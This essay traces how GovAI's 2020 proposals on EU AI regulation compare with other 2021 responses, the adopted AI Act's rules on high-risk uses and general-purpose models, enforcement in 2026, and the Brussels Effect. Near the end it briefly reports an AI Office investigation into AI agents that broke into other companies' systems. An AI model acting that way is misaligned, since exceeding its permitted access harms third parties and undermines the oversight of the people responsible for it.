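An understaffed authority depends on other people to bring it cases. Under the draft, authorities would get their information mainly from companies, with users reporting to providers and providers reporting to authorities. People harmed by a system had no right to complain to the authority or to sue under the Act, and consumer groups could not complain on anyone's behalf. Authorities had to have a complaints procedure, but only parties with duties under the Act could challenge the authorities' decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this would make enforcement weaker than under data protection law, where individuals' complaints have led to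 important court rulings but enforcement is still slow. They welcomed the public product database, which might help journalists and campaigners find illegal systems, but expected it to achieve much less without a right of complaint. As a modest alternative, they pointed to the EU's timber rules, under which authorities should try to check a trader when outsiders raise "substantiated concerns".

GovAI did not discuss a right to complain in its 2020 response. It came closest when it assumed, in its remarks on interpretability, that injured people can sue under liability law, and when it suggested paying third parties for incident reports. A rejected job applicant who suspected the software was at fault might have qualified for such a payment, but GovAI did not propose requiring any authority to investigate the report or reply to it.

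## Other responses to the draft and the law that was adopted

Several organisations that commented on the draft Act in 2021 raised points GovAI had made about the White Paper a year earlier, while others wanted a narrower law. Before adopting the draft, the Parliament and the Council changed it considerably, especially its treatment of general-purpose systems.

### Three responses from 2021

Clarke and colleagues, the researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, came closest to GovAI's position. They supported the risk-based approach but expected the list of high-risk uses to go out of date, because the Commission could add uses only within the eight areas in Annex III. They proposed deleting that condition and letting the Commission add systems that pose a substantial risk of harm to society. Their example was a digital personal assistant that might give financial, legal or medical advice, which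 the eight areas did not appear to cover. The assistant might also promote certain products or ideologies, which could harm markets and democracies without measurably harming any one user.

GovAI's first proposal would have removed the eight areas and let the Commission extend the most expensive part of the law to any industry without new legislation. The Parliament and the Council kept the areas in the final Act, but Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every four years whether the law needs new ones.

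Clarke and colleagues also asked who would be responsible when one company adapts another's general language model, such as GPT-3, for decisions in law or healthcare. The draft did not make this clear, and they wanted the Commission to settle it before such models dominated the market. Like GovAI, they asked for an incident database, which they thought the Commission could build by anonymising the reports providers already had to file. They went further than GovAI on complaints, proposing that users, unions, campaign groups and whistleblowers be able to take concerns to the authorities.

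The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its response two days before the deadline. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, from a digital ethics website in Utrecht, the institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) asked the EU to account for the full and future risks of AI, protect fundamental rights better and encourage innovation. To illustrate the risks, the institute pointed out that GPT-3 often wrote sentences linking Muslims with shootings and bombs.

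In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), national AI associations from seven countries, including Germany, France and Poland, asked for a narrower law. They complained that almost any software could count as AI under the draft, and wanted the definition to cover only "real AI applications". They called the requirements for training data unrealistic, since even representative data can mislead. They also wanted start-ups that had not yet found a market to be able to test products without involving the authorities.

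The European AI Forum also asked for some stricter rules, including a wider ban on biometric surveillance with no exceptions for particular crimes. It wanted the Act's duties and bans to cover other technology with an equivalent effect, so that nobody could avoid them by using a technique outside the definition of AI. This works against its request for a narrower definition. Removing an old-fashioned scoring formula from the definition achieves very little if the formula must still follow the same rules as a machine-learning program that does the same job.

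### General-purpose systems from 2021 to 2024

The Council's first compromise text, which the Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November 2021, would have exempted general-purpose systems. The high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose, so the presidency declared that these systems did not have one. Selling or using such a system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). But Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) notes that the Act would still apply when someone used the system in combination with a high-risk application.

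The duties would then have fallen on whoever built that application. If a firm of ten people had built a CV-screening program on GPT-3, the firm would have had to show that the training data was relevant and representative, even though only OpenAI had it.

The Future of Life Institute criticized the exemption in the spring of 2022, partly for this reason. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that a single flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products, and that the original developer was best placed to find it. The institute wanted a notified body to check each system before release so that companies downstream would not have to repeat the work. GovAI had similarly objected in 2020 that self-assessment would burden small businesses.

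A developer cannot assess uses it has not thought of, and the institute conceded that nobody can foresee every use. It therefore proposed that developers comply fully with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but with the other requirements only as far as possible.

France held the Council presidency by then, and in May 2022 it dropped the exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the new text covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties. The Council kept these systems within the Act when it unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the Commission would adapt the duties later through implementing acts.

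OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for "foundation models", the large trained models behind products like ChatGPT. A policy brief with more than 75 endorsers, reproduced in Ken on Threats' *Five Considerations To Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, argued against any exemption and against rules written only with chatbots in mind.

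Days before the last round of talks, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-3, from a general-purpose system, which is a product built on one. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying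 to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this class under Article 51 if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that they are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

The Act also settles who is responsible when an employer runs CVs through a general document-sorting tool. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This protects the tool's developer, but the employer may not expect to be responsible.

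In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argued that the rules for models still leave a gap. They classify a model as either posing systemic risk or not, with no degrees between, and largely leave its developer to decide what the risks are. Products built on the model escape close oversight unless they fall into one of the high-risk categories. For example, the developer of a model behind a personal assistant may have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has to assess the assistant as a source of medical advice. GovAI and Clarke and colleagues had both used personal assistants as examples of what the rules might miss.

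### GovAI's requests and the adopted law

The table compares GovAI's 2020 requests with the Act as adopted in 2024. It leaves out requests for research funding and international cooperation, which mostly concerned EU programmes and diplomacy.

| GovAI's request in 2020 | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI: no request | Article 3(1): a system that infers how to generate outputs | Nothing to compare |
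| Define risk by likelihood and severity | Article 3(2): probability of harm combined with severity | Adopted |
| Clarify the rules for multi-sector and general-purpose applications | Articles 25, 51, 53 and 55 | Partly adopted |
| Consider harm to public interests | Article 3(65): effects on society, but only for the most capable models | Partly adopted |
| Consider the scale of use | Article 7 for the high-risk list; Annex XIII for models | Partly adopted |
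| Independent assessment of high-risk applications | Article 43: self-assessment for seven of the eight areas | Not adopted, except for some products and biometric systems |
| Joint testing in tightly coupled systems | Article 15: resilience to errors from interaction with other systems | Partly adopted |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Article 50: other disclosures only | Not adopted |
| A shared incident database | Articles 55 and 73: reports of serious incidents | Partly adopted |
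| Regular review | Article 112: yearly check of the high-risk list and bans; full review every four years | Adopted |

The definition of AI changed a great deal, although GovAI had not asked for this. In 2021, the Slovenian presidency had already narrowed it to systems that work out how to reach an objective by "learning, reasoning or modelling", to exclude traditional software. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and refers to "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Danish government and the European AI Forum largely got the narrower definition they had asked for.

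The Act gives more weight to scale for models than for products. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, including the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can count these users after release, which avoids the main difficulty with GovAI's suggestion, that providers would have to forecast how many users they would have. However, the provider of a CV-screening program still has the same duties regardless of how many people use it.

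GovAI's firmest request was for independent assessment, and lawmakers rejected it more clearly than any other. The final Article 43 keeps the Commission's approach almost unchanged, requiring outside checks mainly for products that already needed them under other laws.

It is less clear whether the law follows GovAI's proposal on incident reporting. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure is disrupted. The duty covers harm that has happened, so an employer and a provider who catch a faulty ranking of applicants before it causes harm may have nothing to report. The database GovAI proposed would have included such near misses.

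Article 85 of the Act also contains a right that GovAI had not requested. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act's rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. A rejected job applicant could do this, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work and need not give the applicant a decision.

### The law in December 2026

The high-risk rules, the subject of most of GovAI's requests, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The company selling the CV-screening program therefore has until December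 2027 to prepare, more than six years after the Commission published its draft.

The rules on general-purpose models are further along. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that providers' duties began in August 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and order changes. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

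Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, two of the additions Clarke and colleagues wanted in 2021.

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act applied. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

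Others have since shared GovAI's worry about self-assessment. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three research and advocacy groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for example about computing power and test results. Verification would take staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the three groups, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

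### Whether GovAI influenced the Act

The Act contains several things GovAI asked for, but so many others asked for them that it is hard to infer GovAI's influence from the overlap. Clarke and colleagues wanted rules for general-purpose systems, attention to societal harm and scheduled reviews. *A Civil Society Statement*, from 114 civil society organisations, also called for the law to address AI's effects on society and to be future-proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) had a section on conflicts of interest, the subject of one of GovAI's less common requests. The Act did not adopt GovAI's version of that request.

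Some respondents also drew on the same research. The Centre for the Governance of AI supported its proposal for an incident database by citing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper that Haydn Belfield co-wrote. Belfield also co-wrote the Cambridge and Valencia response, which cited the same paper. If an official had taken up the idea, it would be hard to tell who it had come from.

ChatGPT may also explain some of the rules on general-purpose models. It cannot explain the decision to cover these systems at all, because the French presidency dropped the exemption six months before ChatGPT existed. The Parliament's text later added separate duties for the models themselves, and ChatGPT probably influenced those much more than any submission from 2020 or 2021 did.

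Even a close similarity between a response and a legislative text may not show influence. The Future of Life Institute proposed new articles numbered 4a, 4b and 4c in its brief of May 2022, and the French presidency added articles with the same numbers in its text of the same month. But the institute mentioned in its brief that the presidency was already considering moving the provision to Article 4a, so the numbering may have come from the Council.

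The Slovenian presidency's summary of its changes attributes them to written contributions from 18 member states and discussions in the Council. It contains no direct evidence of GovAI's influence, such as a statement from a lawmaker or official that GovAI's work had prompted an amendment. A government could have borrowed an argument from GovAI without mentioning it.

People from these organisations had a more visible role after the Act passed. In 2024 the Commission made Markus Anderljung, one of the people credited with GovAI's 2020 response, a vice-chair of a working group drafting the code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another author of the Cambridge and Valencia response, chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. These appointments show that the Commission valued their expertise, but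 they are not evidence that it had acted on their earlier submissions.

### The "Brussels Effect"

GovAI cared about the wording of the AI Act partly because it believed the law would affect other countries. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined this in a GovAI report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The legal scholar Anu Bradford had coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

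The de facto effect depends on what a rule requires. Suppose an American company has to spend €3 million on better training data before it can sell its CV-screening program in the EU. Selling the improved program everywhere then costs nothing extra, while maintaining a separate version for other markets might cost €500,000 a year, so the company will probably sell one version. If the EU instead requires each customer to have a trained person review the program's rankings, the cost recurs with every customer, and the company has no reason to insist on a reviewer in Texas.

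Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They also expected the Act to be the first influential attempt to turn general principles about trustworthy AI into specific requirements, which other governments might copy. A definition in the Act could therefore help or cause problems well outside Europe, depending on how well it was drafted.

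In 2020, GovAI had also suggested that the EU could have influence abroad through international standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where European expertise could make global standards more robust. It thought the White Paper paid too little attention to these bodies. This influence would not depend on access to the European market, but the EU would have to persuade other countries, including China and the United States, that its standards were good.

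The postponement of the high-risk rules has delayed any test of Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction, because companies do not yet have to build compliant versions of high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models already apply to American developers, but the EU was also renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report that Uuk cites.
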